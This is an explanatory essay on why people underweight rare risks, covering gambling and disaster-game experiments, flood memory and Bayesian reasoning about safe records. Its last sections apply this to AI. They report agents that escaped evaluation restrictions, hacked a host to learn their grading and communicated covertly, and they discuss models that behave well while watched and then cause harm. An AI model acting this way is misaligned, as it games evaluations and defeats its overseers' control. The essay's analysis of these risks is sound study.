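|---|---|---|---|
| Losing 20 instead of nothing | 24 | 27% | 80% |
| A slightly worse result than usual | 40 | 22% | 81% |
| Gaining 18 instead of nothing | 20 | 21% | 23% |

The rare event in the last row was a gain, so the low rate of gambling there also indicates underweighting. All 20 students in that experiment overestimated the chance of the gain but underweighted it when choosing. People's memory for painful losses therefore can't fully explain the overestimates.

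Other experiments have found accurate estimates. Barron and Ursino cite a 2009 sampling-paradigm study by Ungemach, Chater and Stewart, whose participants judged the probabilities accurately but still underweighted rare events. Neither accurate estimates nor overestimates support the idea that people underweight a rare event because they underestimate how common it is.

### Showing the odds and paying for accuracy

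If people overestimate the loss because they don't know the odds, telling them the odds should help. *The impact of descriptions and incentives on the simultaneous underweighting and overestimation* (Liang, Konstantinidis and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 80 students at the University of New South Wales. The students faced the same choice as Barron and Yechiam's participants for 120 rounds, in which the 20-point loss came up exactly 18 times. Half of them always saw on screen that the gamble had a "15% chance of -20; 85% chance of 0". All the students gave estimates in the last 80 rounds.

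Students who could see the odds gave a mean estimate of 28% and gambled 71% of the time, compared with 30% and 70% for the others. The groups were small enough that a modest difference could have gone undetected, but even the students who could see the correct figure gave a mean estimate nearly twice as high.

The description did seem to make students react less to a loss they had just had. Without it, they gambled in 60% of rounds immediately after a loss and 72% of other rounds. With it, they gambled in 70% and 71%, respectively.

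In a second experiment with 132 students, 44 in each group, Liang and colleagues varied what the students earned money for. None of the students saw a written description of the odds.

| What affected students' pay | Mean estimate | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Their choices | 33% | 72% |
| Their choices and the accuracy of their estimates | 26% | 76% |
| Only the accuracy of their estimates, with no choices to make | 16% | Not applicable |

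Paying for accuracy reduced the overestimation, even though the sums were small. A student in the second group whose estimates were 20 percentage points off in all 80 rounds would have lost 40 Australian cents. The last group's accuracy is harder to interpret because these students faced a higher penalty for errors and also had no choices to make or points to lose. Liang and colleagues suggest that the prospect of losing points distracts people from tracking how often the loss occurs.

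The payment rule may also have changed how students understood the question. They had to estimate the chance of a loss in the next round, which someone might take as a request to predict that round's outcome. A penalty for departing from the correct probability may have made it clearer that the researchers wanted a long-run frequency.

### Trying to predict the next round

Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, argue that people's beliefs and choices are mostly consistent. They reanalysed the 2017 experiments and ran a new one with 240 people, which used different amounts and had versions with gains and losses. As before, people who had to choose overestimated the rare event on average but chose as if they underweighted it.

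The researchers then examined how each person's estimates changed with the number of rounds since the last rare event. If people thought the order was random, their estimates should not have depended on this number. But estimates were best described as flat for only 23% of the 372 people in the second 2017 experiment and the new one. For another 26%, estimates changed steadily, typically rising as the rare event seemed increasingly due. For the remaining 51%, estimates followed a curve, typically rising and then falling. In all, 77% seemed to be looking for a pattern in random outcomes.

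People's choices generally followed these changing estimates. For 83% of participants, a higher estimate of the rare event went with a lower chance of choosing the gamble. At the end, participants were asked how many of these events they had seen. The group averages were between 14.6 and 15.5, slightly below the true number of 18. People seem to have remembered roughly how often the event occurred, even though many had given much higher probabilities during the rounds.

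A made-up example shows how consistent choices can look contradictory. Suppose a person plays 20 rounds with a sure loss of 3 and a 15% chance of losing 20. In 16 rounds, she expects no loss, puts the chance at 10% and gambles. In the other four, she thinks a loss is due, puts the chance at 90% and takes the sure loss. Each choice makes sense given her estimate for that round. Her average estimate is:

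(16 × 10% + 4 × 90%) / 20 = 26%

She gambles in 80% of rounds because she mistakenly thinks that she can tell when the loss will come. She never held a steady belief that the chance of a loss was 26%, but if a researcher looks only at these averages, she seems to hold that belief and ignore it when choosing.

Averaging across people can create the same appearance. If three people always say 10% and gamble, while a fourth always says 75% and takes the sure loss, the group's mean estimate is about 26% and it gambles 75% of the time, even though no one in it is inconsistent. Barron and Yechiam found both tendencies in individual students, which averaging across people can't explain, but averaging over each student's rounds can.

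Trying to predict random outcomes also tends to raise the average estimate, because when the true probability is 15%, there is much more room to guess too high than too low. Liang and colleagues noticed that estimates clustered around 0% and 50%, and someone who alternated between those two answers would average 25%.

The new experiment is further evidence that beliefs affect choices. When the researchers also paid people for accurate estimates, the estimates fell and people gambled more. The difference in gambling was statistically reliable, unlike the 4-point difference in 2017.

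But the case for consistency is incomplete. Szollosi and colleagues inferred a belief in patterns from how estimates changed, not from people's own explanations. Their 83% figure reflects only the direction of the relationship between estimates and choices, and about half of the participants would show that direction by chance if the two were unrelated.

People's choices right after a loss also don't seem fully consistent with their estimates of the risk. In the second 2017 experiment, students paid only for their choices estimated the chance of a loss at 25% in the round after a loss, compared with 34% in other rounds. Yet across the two groups that made choices, students gambled less after a loss (66% compared with 76%).

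People may also overestimate rare events while underweighting them in decisions only in certain tasks. Zhang and Dai (2023), in *Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision*, studied how people judge whether two characteristics go together, such as a person's favourite sport and preferred brand. People who saw cases one at a time judged the relationships to be weaker than people who read the same totals in a table, and their related decisions were also more moderate. Zhang and Dai attributed both results to estimates that had shifted towards the middle, and found no support for the idea that people overestimated rare cases but underweighted them when deciding.

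### When a poll and behaviour point in opposite directions

Barron and Yechiam also found a conflict between judged risk and reported behaviour outside the laboratory. Suicide bombers attacked in Israel on 71 of the 700 days up to the end of August 2002. Soon afterwards, the researchers asked 43 students how cautious they had been when a fatal attack had occurred the day before and when none had. Another 42 students rated the chance of an attack in the same two situations. Both groups used a scale from 1 to 5.

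Students reported being more cautious after a fatal attack, with an average rating of 3.56 compared with 2.58 after a quiet day. But those who rated the risk thought another attack was less likely after a fatal one, at 2.21 compared with 3.52. Attacks were actually almost twice as likely on the day after an attack, although this difference was only marginally significant. Researchers could therefore have concluded that people felt either safer or less safe after a bombing, depending on whether they asked about perceived risk or precautions. Both measures relied on students' recollections, so the study can't show how they actually behaved.

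In the money experiments, the conflict between estimates and choices was reversed. Barron and Yechiam's students put the chance of a loss at nearly twice its true level, yet they usually took the gamble. The estimates and the choices were both measured correctly, but neither measure is a substitute for the other.

A person can also sincerely say a risk is high yet act as if it were negligible because they are judging it over different periods. If a disaster independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each day, the chance that it happens at least once in 1,000 days is 63%. Someone can therefore be right that the disaster is likely over that period but unlikely today. If they base each day's decisions only on that day's risk, they may never take precautions against the long-term risk they described.

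Other people may accept a risk because they value the benefits that come with it. In the research on smoking that Barron and Yechiam cite, smokers gave high estimates of the danger but considered the pleasure worth it. Smoking alone doesn't show that they had forgotten the risk or thought it was small.

Stated probabilities can still help predict who will be more careful. In Barron and Yechiam's second experiment, students who gave higher estimates tended to gamble less, with a correlation of −0.48, even though the group gambled 81% of the time. A poll about AI could likewise identify the people most likely to take precautions, even if most of those who report a high risk take none.

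## When the rare event is a catastrophe

Most losses in these experiments were no more than a few dozen points, worth very little money. A catastrophe is extreme as well as rare, and the two properties could affect choices in opposite ways. People who learn from experience tend to give rare outcomes too little weight. But the students in Ludvig and Spetch's experiment avoided an even chance of losing 40 points, possibly because they remembered the largest losses best. If people also remember a rare disaster unusually well, small gambles may be a poor guide to how they treat catastrophes.

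### When the rare loss is also the worst outcome

Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, studied both tendencies in one experiment. They recruited 250 students at the University of Alberta and excluded nine who often picked the worse option when one was clearly better, leaving 241. The students chose between pictures of doors and saw both outcomes after every choice. Their points earned them a cash bonus.

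For one group, the rare outcomes were a loss of 40 points and a gain of 40 points, which were "extreme" only in being the worst and best results in the experiment. For the other group, the rare outcome was always 0, in the middle of the range. Each gamble had the same average payoff as the sure option beside it. Each student made 288 of these choices, so an average student saw about 29 rare outcomes. The table shows choices in the second half of the experiment.

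| Sure option | Gamble | Rare outcome (10%) | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing 4 | 10% chance of losing 40 | Worst in the set | 79.1% |
| Gaining 4 | 10% chance of gaining 40 | Best in the set | 24.4% |
| Gaining 36 | 90% chance of gaining 40 | Gaining nothing | 91.3% |
| Losing 36 | 90% chance of losing 40 | Losing nothing | 6.7% |

In all four rows, the students chose as if they underweighted the rare outcome. A general taste for gambling with losses can't explain this, because they almost always refused the gamble in the last row.

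Mason and colleagues compared the first row with the third to measure the effect of extremity, since the rare outcome is unwelcome in both. Students gambled about 12 percentage points less often when the rare outcome was also the worst in the set. Making a rare welcome outcome extreme raised the rate of gambling by about 18 points. Nearly four in five choices still risked the worst loss available, so extremity reduced underweighting but did not reverse it.

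The 12-point difference may overstate how much extra weight the students gave to the rare loss. The first row concerns losses and the third gains, which people may treat differently. In the third row, the common outcome of 40 was also the best in that group's set. Students who remembered extreme outcomes well would have found that gamble more attractive for this reason alone, which would widen the difference.

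In the sample-of-N model, people recall a few past rounds at random, regardless of how memorable the outcomes were. When N is 3, the model therefore predicts 73% gambling in both rows. Mason and colleagues got a better match by making extreme outcomes 5% more likely to enter the sample. If that means 5 percentage points, the 40-point loss makes up 15% of what people recall instead of 10%, and predicted gambling falls to 0.85^3, or 61%. In the third row, the rare zero falls to 5% of what they recall, and predicted gambling rises to 0.95^3, or 86%. The predicted difference between the rows is now in the right direction, although people gambled more than predicted in both.

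### Villages that suffer disasters

A loss of 40 points is still trivial. In 2016 Newell, Rakow, Yechiam and Sambur published experiments with a game in which a disaster could wipe out the earnings of dozens of rounds. Ben Newell described the experiments in an article for The Conversation. In each of 400 rounds, the players, mostly university students, chose which of three villages to live in. One was safe but paid little. The other two paid more but suffered disasters, and players knew the risks before they chose.

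Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022), in *The day after the disaster*, give the details of the game. In one risky village, a disaster struck in 1 round in 10 and hit 9% of the houses on average. In the other, it struck in only 1 round in 100 but hit 90% of them. The risk to any one house was therefore the same in both villages:

0.10 × 0.09 = 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009

Someone who lived in a risky village for all 400 rounds could expect 3.6 disasters and had a 2.7% chance of avoiding them all. A house in the safe village earned about 10 points a round. The published averages imply that a house in a risky village earned about 15 points in a round without a disaster. Residents lost an average of 541 points per disaster in one half of the game and 819 in the other, or roughly the earnings from 36 and 55 rounds without a disaster. With the smaller loss, all three villages had almost the same average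 payoff. With the larger loss, the average payoff in the risky villages was 25% lower than in the safe one.

Newell's team varied what players found out after each round. Some learned only whether a disaster had hit their own house. Others learned about any disaster in their own village, and a third group learned about disasters in both risky villages, wherever they lived. The third group saw the most disasters, yet it took the most risk. Newell attributes this to the players also seeing how often nothing happened in the risky villages. About 89% of rounds passed without a disaster in any village.

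Newell links this to reactions to real disasters. After the Loma Prieta earthquake in northern California, house sales suggested that buyers saw less risk as information about the location and rate of earthquakes spread. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, people in unaffected areas became less worried about waves large enough to warrant evacuation. Other explanations are possible. For example, people may have judged these waves against the enormous ones they had just seen on the news.

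The laboratory result is also weaker than it first seemed. A later pooled analysis included 60 players from each of the two original experiments. In 2019 some of the same researchers repeated the comparison between news of one village and news of all of them in a preregistered study with 242 players. They did not find the predicted increase in risk-taking. It remains plausible that seeing more uneventful rounds makes people bolder, but the village experiments are weak evidence for it.

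These experiments are better evidence that people will accept a large, known risk. Across seven experiments with 841 players, including the original two and the replication, players chose a risky village 59% of the time when the average payoffs were equal, and still did so 48% of the time when living there was a losing strategy. A table of the risks stayed on the screen throughout, so players were choosing from both description and experience.

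Players made their first choice before they had any experience of the villages. Liang and colleagues report in supplementary materials that players slightly preferred the risky villages even then, contrary to the idea that people overweight rare events they have only read about. When the risky villages had the lower average payoff, exactly half of first choices went to them. This isn't strong evidence against overweighting, because two of the three villages were risky, so a player choosing at random would have picked a risky one two times in three. A player with 400 choices to make also gives up little by using the first to explore.

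Two other studies with simulated hazards also found a lot of risk-taking. In Royal's (2016) *Dynamics in Risk Taking with a Low-Probability Hazard*, people who were offered insurance against a rare disaster took more risk when they faced the hazard repeatedly than when they made one-off decisions. In *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions* (Plonsky, Roth and Erev, 2021), groups played a repeated game that resembled a pandemic. The 312 participants in its two experiments behaved as the researchers had predicted from the underweighting of rare events, and they clearly preferred the dangerous option in the basic version of the game.

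### What people do after a disaster

Liang and colleagues pooled the seven village experiments and found 1,611 cases in which a disaster hit a player's house. Of the 841 players, 681 lost points this way at least once. After the first such loss, 70% moved house in the next round, even though the game deducted points for every move. Only 25% moved in the second round after the loss, and 20% in the third.

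Players reacted more strongly to large disasters than to small ones. After a disaster that hit most of the village, 52% left, compared with 28% after one that hit only a few houses. The player's own loss and the risk of staying were about the same in both cases, so the number of neighbours whose houses were hit seems to explain the difference. Players who stayed after a large disaster also took longer to decide than those who stayed after a small one.

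This fits a long-standing finding in psychology that people tend to rate rare accidents with many victims, such as nuclear accidents, as worse than hazards that harm a few people at a time. But reacting more strongly didn't always make players safer. After a large disaster, 31% of players moved to the safe village, while 21% moved to the other risky village, where they had the same chance of losing their house.

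Seeing a disaster nearby also had some effect. The share of players who moved rose by 53 percentage points after a large disaster hit their own house, but by only 14 points after one missed them and hit their neighbours. For small disasters, the increases were 45 and 8 points. A disaster in a different village produced no increase. Real near misses may have a larger effect, because the neighbours in the game were just squares on a map and players had no special reason to care about them.

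Caution did not last even among players who suffered repeatedly. Of the 261 players who lost points to at least three disasters, 18% moved to the safe village after the first, 18% after the second and 21% after the last. Those who moved after an earlier disaster must have returned to a risky village to be hit again. However, players had to spend a lot of time in risky villages to suffer three disasters, so this group included many of the boldest and was not typical.

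### Too much caution after harm

Experience can also make people avoid a rare harm more than its probability justifies. Hertwig and Wulff give the example of a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and then avoids all stove lids, including cold ones. Denrell and March described this hot-stove effect in 2001.

The effect arises because people stop choosing a risky option after bad luck, so they never see the harmless outcomes that would correct their impression that it is dangerous. After good luck, they keep choosing it, and later outcomes correct their impression that it is safe. Showing people the outcomes of options they did not choose should weaken the effect, which would be another reason to expect more risk-taking among players who saw news from every village.

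The hot-stove effect starts only after someone has suffered a loss, so it gives limited protection against very rare harms. Suppose everyone keeps choosing a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss in each round until they lose once, then gives it up for good. About half will have stopped after seven rounds, and 90% after 22. If the chance of a loss is 1 in 1,000, 67% will still be gambling after 400 rounds.

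Harm seems to have similar effects outside the laboratory. Hertwig and Wulff cite research showing that people who lived through economic shocks such as the Great Depression later took fewer financial risks. In a survey of Chinese households, *Disaster experience and resident risk preference* (2023) found that people who had experienced natural or man-made disasters were more averse to risk. Neither finding shows whether this caution was excessive, because these people may have had a more accurate view of how badly things can go.

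This caution can also lead people into a different danger. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. Research that Liang and colleagues cite found that the extra road traffic caused substantially more deaths over the following year than flying would have. Most of these travellers had not been near an attack, so news of a disaster can sometimes change the behaviour of people who were not harmed by it.

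Researchers have tracked how caution changes over time most closely in young drivers. *Do Young Drivers Become Safer After Being Involved in a Collision?* (2017) used cameras and accelerometers in the cars of 254 drivers aged 16 and 17. Forty-one had a severe collision, and in the following month their cars made significantly fewer of the sudden movements that indicate risky driving. According to HealthDay's *Serious crash often a wake up call for teen drivers*, rapid acceleration fell by 34%. It began to rise again after about two months but stayed below its earlier level.

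Part of that lasting improvement may be unrelated to the crash, since drivers who had no collision also gradually became less risky. Some of the initial drop may also be chance, because people are more likely to crash in a month when they drive unusually badly. The rebound is harder to explain in these ways. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that the effect of the crash wore off as the drivers accumulated safe trips.

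Exposure to disasters doesn't always make people more careful. *Cooperation in the face of disaster* (2025) compared people in Sweden and the Philippines playing a game in which they could contribute to a common fund to avert a loss. Swedish participants facing a possible disaster gave more than a control group that faced none in the period before the first check on whether they had contributed enough. Filipino participants, who live with far more real disasters, did not reliably do so, and they described themselves as more willing to take risks. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that disasters caused the difference.

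### How the memory of disasters fades

If harm makes people cautious, the caution may disappear when the people who remember the harm die. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, looked for this effect in what is now the Czech Republic. They studied 1,293 towns and villages founded around the time of seven extreme floods between 1118 and 1845, and measured how high each one stood above the nearest river or stream.

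In the 25 years after a flood, people founded new settlements on higher ground than they had in the 25 years before it. In the next 25 years, the average height of new settlements returned to roughly its level before the flood. The third and fourth 25-year periods showed no clear further trend. Fanta and colleagues conclude that respect for floods depends on living witnesses, and that stories and chronicles are a poor substitute.

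Their evidence for this explanation is indirect, because they measured where people built and not what people remembered. They used the basin of the Vltava, the river that flows through Prague, as the test area and the rest of the country as a control. The same rise and fall appeared in the control area, where the initial rise was even larger. They say that many of the floods also hit the control area, which is plausible but leaves no unaffected region for comparison. Settlers may also have remembered the floods and decided that daily access to water was worth the danger. A separate analysis of 252 settlements in mapped river valleys found no overall difference in the share built in flood zones before and after the floods.

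Physical reminders may help keep a catastrophe in public memory. *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* identifies 16 floods in those two years, but only one, the Magdalena Flood, was remembered. Local people had marked its height on the walls of well-known buildings, apparently on a scale that was new in the German lands. Chroniclers may also have made it famous by writing about it more than the others.

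Hertwig and Wulff give the present-day example of Mount Vesuvius, where nearly 800,000 people live in the most dangerous zone despite warnings from volcanologists and offers of money to leave. The last eruption was in March 1944, so most of them have never seen one. Successful prevention can also leave people without experience of a danger. Because of vaccination, few parents remember measles, and some may conclude that the disease is nothing to worry about.

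### Harms that nobody has seen

In all these studies, the harm had happened at least once, to the person, a neighbour or an earlier generation. The students in Mason and colleagues' study saw the large loss repeatedly. But some catastrophes people worry about have never happened to anyone.

Hertwig and Wulff note that research on the description-experience gap does not address cases in which people have neither descriptions nor experience of a risk, as may have been true of scientists in Wuhan when they first heard of a new disease. When people have predicted a catastrophe but never seen it, they have both descriptions of it and experience in which it did not happen.

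The effect that reduced underweighting in Mason and colleagues' experiment may be missing for such a catastrophe. An extreme loss seems to influence choices because people recall it more readily than an ordinary outcome, but they can't recall an event that never occurred. In the model with three remembered rounds, a person who has seen the 40-point loss at its true rate gambles 73% of the time, or 61% if extreme outcomes are easier to recall. A person in the model who has seen only zeros gambles 100% of the time, whether the unseen loss is 40 points or 40,000.

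This is an inference from the experiments, not a result that any of them found. It also assumes that people choose only by recalling what has happened to them, which is doubtful. People can imagine a disaster from a story or a film, or compare it with something similar that did happen. Klingebiel and Zhu noted that people may worry about outcomes they have never seen, even when no such outcomes exist. The village players' reactions to near misses suggest that a smaller or nearby harm can partly take the place of a direct one. Most people who rate nuclear accidents as highly dangerous have never experienced one, although rating a danger is different from choosing how to act on it.

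We can't settle the question by looking at the 160 village players who never lost a house. Many of them avoided disasters by living in the safe village, so they were probably more cautious to begin with. Others could see disasters hit their neighbours.

In a direct test, experimenters would tell everyone the true odds and show them the outcomes of both options after every choice, so that what people saw did not depend on what they chose. With a 1% chance of a loss in each of 100 rounds, about 37% of people would never see the loss, by chance. The experimenters would also randomly decide whether that loss was the worst outcome in the set or an unremarkable one, and adjust the sure option so that both options had the same average payoff.

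If the inference is right, making the loss extreme should reduce gambling among people who have seen it and have little effect on those who have not. If it reduces gambling equally in both groups, reading about an extreme loss is enough, and the inference is wrong. The test measures a difference between two differences, so detecting an effect of the same size would take about four times as many people as a simple comparison of extreme and ordinary losses.

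## What a run of safe trials is evidence for

A run of safe trials is evidence of safety, so some fall in perceived risk is reasonable. People who choose from experience tend to give rare harms too little weight, but a fall in perceived risk is a bias only if it is larger than the evidence warrants. The size of the warranted fall depends on the number of trials, what the person had reason to believe beforehand and whether the trials could have revealed the harm.

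### Estimating a risk that has not yet occurred

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed an estimate that needs only the number of trials. After n safe trials, his rule of succession puts the chance of harm on the next one at:

1/(n + 2)

The rule assumes that, before the first trial, every level of risk from 0% to 100% was equally likely. Averaged over all those levels, the chance of n safe trials in a row is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + 1 in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that n safe trials will be followed by another, (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance of harm on the next trial is therefore 1/(n + 2), which is 1 in 1,002 after 1,000 safe trials.

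The rule of three gives a cautious upper limit instead of a best estimate. The chance of n safe trials, (1 − p)^n, is 5% when the risk per trial, p, is about 3/n, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound. After 1,000 safe trials, the bound is 0.3%. If the risk were any higher, 1,000 safe trials in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

A 95% confidence bound of 0.3% is different from a 95% probability that the risk is below 0.3%, which requires starting with some belief about the risk and updating it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) draws this distinction for self-driving cars. With the rule of three, a carmaker would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars kill fewer than one person per 100 million miles. A carmaker that updates a prior belief might need more or fewer miles, depending on how good its other reasons for confidence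 are.

Few people hold Laplace's uniform prior, though it is convenient. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that this prior can make engineers dangerously optimistic when failures are rare or absent, because it adds assumptions they can't justify.

### Twenty quiet years near Vesuvius

Hertwig and Wulff apply Laplace's rule to someone who has lived for 20 years in the most dangerous zone around Mount Vesuvius. After those 7,305 days without an eruption, the rule gives a 1 in 7,307 chance of one tomorrow, so the resident can be more than 99.9% sure of another quiet day. They call this model of the resident's beliefs simplistic.

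The figure sounds reassuring mainly because it covers only one day. Under the same rule, the chance of getting through m more trials safely is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For the next 20 years, that is 7,306/14,611, or 50%. The resident who is nearly certain about tomorrow should also expect an even chance of an eruption within 20 years, which is the period that matters to someone deciding whether to move.

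The 50% isn't a sound forecast either, because it depends on a starting belief that an eruption was as likely as not on the resident's first day, and on how long the resident has lived there. Counting in years, a resident's 20 quiet years give a 4.5% chance of an eruption in the next year, while the 82 quiet years since the same volcano's last eruption give 1.2%.

The days also aren't independent tests, because a volcano that is quiet today will probably be quiet tomorrow, however dangerous it is over a century. The rule also leaves out everything people know from other sources, including that Vesuvius has erupted before. A volcanologist can accept the resident's whole record of quiet days and still disagree with the resident about the risk.

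### One belief, updated in full

Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system is dangerous, meaning that it causes a disaster once per 1,000 uses on average, and a 90% chance that it never causes one. People then use the system 1,000 times without a disaster.

If the system is dangerous, the chance of such a run is 0.999^1,000, or 36.8%. If it is safe, the chance is 100%. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, weights each possibility by how likely it made the evidence:

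(0.10 × 0.368) / (0.10 × 0.368 + 0.90 × 1) = 3.9%

The person should lower their estimate of the chance that the system is dangerous from 10% to 3.9%. The chance of at least one disaster in the next 1,000 uses falls from 6.3% to 2.5%. The safe record does not justify an estimate as low as 0.1%.

Now suppose the system can cause a disaster only under conditions that those 1,000 uses never included, such as having control of a power grid. A safe run was then certain whether or not the system was dangerous, so it isn't evidence either way, and the belief stays at 10%.

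People often don't know which of these cases applies, so the last column below uses an assumed 50% chance that ordinary use of a dangerous system includes the dangerous conditions.

| Safe uses | Belief if use includes the dangerous conditions | Belief if it never does | Belief if the chance is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 10% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 10% | 7.1% |
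| 10,000 | Less than 0.001% | 10% | 5.3% |

In the last column the belief never falls below 5.3%, even after a billion safe uses. By then the person has ruled out a danger that ordinary use would reveal but not one that it wouldn't, so more safe uses can't lower the belief further.

How much a safe run tells us also depends on how often the feared disaster would happen. If it happened once per million uses, 1,000 safe uses would only lower the belief that the danger is real from 10% to 9.99%.

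Engineers who certify safety-critical software use a version of this calculation called conservative Bayesian inference. They state only the beliefs they can defend, such as being 90% confident that a system has no dangerous fault, and then work out the least favourable result consistent with those beliefs. If they need to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the least favourable assumption puts the remaining 10% of the probability just above that rate, because a system with a much higher rate would probably have failed already. The 3.9% in the example is therefore close to a worst case for that claim.

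*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) recommends this caution because the data will in practice contain no catastrophic failures. Operators see only trials without a catastrophe, so their confidence rises whatever the robot's true risk.

A low failure rate is not enough to be confident about a long future. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the chance that software will run without failure shrinks as the required number of future uses grows, down to the probability that it has no fault at all, which is 96.1% in the paper's example.

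### A billion chats with one model

The calculation treats the 1,000 uses as independent. At the opposite extreme, they might all succeed or fail together, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The run would then amount to a single test, and the belief would fall only to 9.99%.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) studies what happens between these extremes, when an assessor suspects that test results are linked. One example is a nuclear reactor's protection system, which is simple enough that it might contain no faults. Each failure-free test raises confidence in such a system, but confidence levels off below 100%. If the assessor can't assume the software has any chance of being fault-free, a long enough run of successes can eventually lower confidence in a conservative analysis. This may be because a very long clean run also makes it more plausible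 that the tests are only repeating one another.

All chats with an AI model share that model's flaws. If a flaw could show up at random in any chat, a billion harmless chats would be excellent evidence of safety, with an upper bound of 3 in a billion on the chance of harm per chat. But a flaw might depend on a condition that all the chats share, such as the date or the lack of access to some tool. The billion chats could then be close to one trial, and a change in that condition could make every copy of the model fail at once.

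The chats are also evidence about only one model. When estimating the chance that the next model will have a disastrous flaw, the relevant number of trials is the number of models released so far. If ten have been safe, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 12 chance for the eleventh, and the 95% upper bound is 26%. (For so few trials, 3/n slightly overstates the bound.) Another billion chats with the tenth model would hardly change either figure.

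### When the system or its surroundings change

Operators of a reactor protection system usually require a test run without failures. If a failure occurs, they take the system offline, fix it and start a new run, because the earlier tests were of a different system. AI developers replace their models often, but a user may see the same product name throughout and keep a single count of safe uses across all the models.

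Discarding the record of safe trials with each new version would waste information, since a new version usually resembles the old one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for using a self-driving car's safe operation before a software change to support a claim that it is safe after the change. These methods depend on an explicit assumption, for example that the change was an improvement.

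The surroundings can change even if the software doesn't. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving car that drives the same roads in autumn and winter, then in spring and summer. Situations that matter for safety occur at different rates in the new season. The assessor has to state how confident they are that driving is at least as safe as before, and the calculation includes that confidence.

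As a simplified example, suppose 1,000 safe uses have reduced a user's estimate of the chance that an AI model is dangerous from 10% to 3.9%, and the developer then releases a successor. The user thinks there is an 80% chance that the safety record carries over completely and a 20% chance that it is irrelevant. The user's estimate for the successor should be 0.8 × 3.9% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 5.1%. If the successor is more capable, even 10% may be too low a starting point, because that estimate was for a weaker model.

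### Uses that do not resemble the feared situation

Many feared AI catastrophes involve systems more capable than today's, acting with less supervision. A chat about a recipe doesn't test what a system would do if it ran for weeks with access to money, computers and other AI agents. The user is therefore in, or close to, the column of the table above where the belief never changes.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that until highly capable AI systems exist, there can be no decisive evidence about whether they will be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. It adds that most current techniques for preventing misalignment are expected to work only over a limited range of capabilities. On this argument, neither the safe use of weaker systems nor their failures can settle whether stronger ones will be safe or catastrophic.

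Some recent incidents came closer to the feared conditions. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and a model has little opportunity to do anything similar in an ordinary chat.

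Such incidents can be stronger evidence than a great many uneventful chats. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain theory of AI danger is true. If the theory is true, incidents like these had a 60% chance of happening by now, and if the rival view is true, they had a 20% chance. After the incidents, the person's belief in the theory should rise from 10% to 25%. These numbers are invented for illustration. A person who counts only disasters will treat these months as uneventful and lower their estimate when they should have raised it.

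### The case for trusting the record

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give strong reasons to take evidence from real use seriously, because it reveals failures that testing misses. The health software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the diagnosis in past records but didn't help predict new cases. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected people to continue for more than a few turns.

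If real use exposes flaws this readily, the absence of a certain kind of failure after heavy use is evidence against any theory that predicted it. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that a theory was true, when that theory gave even odds of a major AI disaster by now, should have lowered that 10% to 5.3% when none occurred. A theory that predicts disaster only from more capable systems isn't weakened, but its supporters can't point to a record of successful predictions either. They have to defend it by argument and by looking for the earlier signs it predicts.

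Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that a system has to perform reliably where less is at stake before organisations let it make important decisions. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory. Self-driving cars developed this way over more than two decades, with each improvement allowing tests in slightly harder conditions.

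Expanding use in steps addresses the problem of resemblance. If a safe record resembles the next step, and each step adds new evidence, the record need not resemble the final, most dangerous use. Engineers have formalised this idea for self-driving cars as "confidence bootstrapping", in which early restrictions limit the risk while safe operation provides evidence for relaxing them.

The approach works only if the steps are small and failures appear before the stakes are high. Competition could lead companies to take larger steps than their evidence supports, although Narayanan and Kapoor found no examples of rapid AI adoption in highly consequential tasks when they wrote their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. A harder case is a system that behaves well while it is weak or being observed, then causes harm once it has enough power. At each step before that, it would behave just as a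 safe system would. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they treat it as an engineering problem. Developers can look for deception by examining a model's internal workings and using other AI systems, as well as by watching its behaviour. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the safety case rests on these checks as well as on the record of safe trials.

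They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Further measurements of the asteroid's path resolved the uncertainty. Counting a century of days without an impact would have provided much weaker evidence, and observing more harmless chats may be closer to that than to measuring an orbit.

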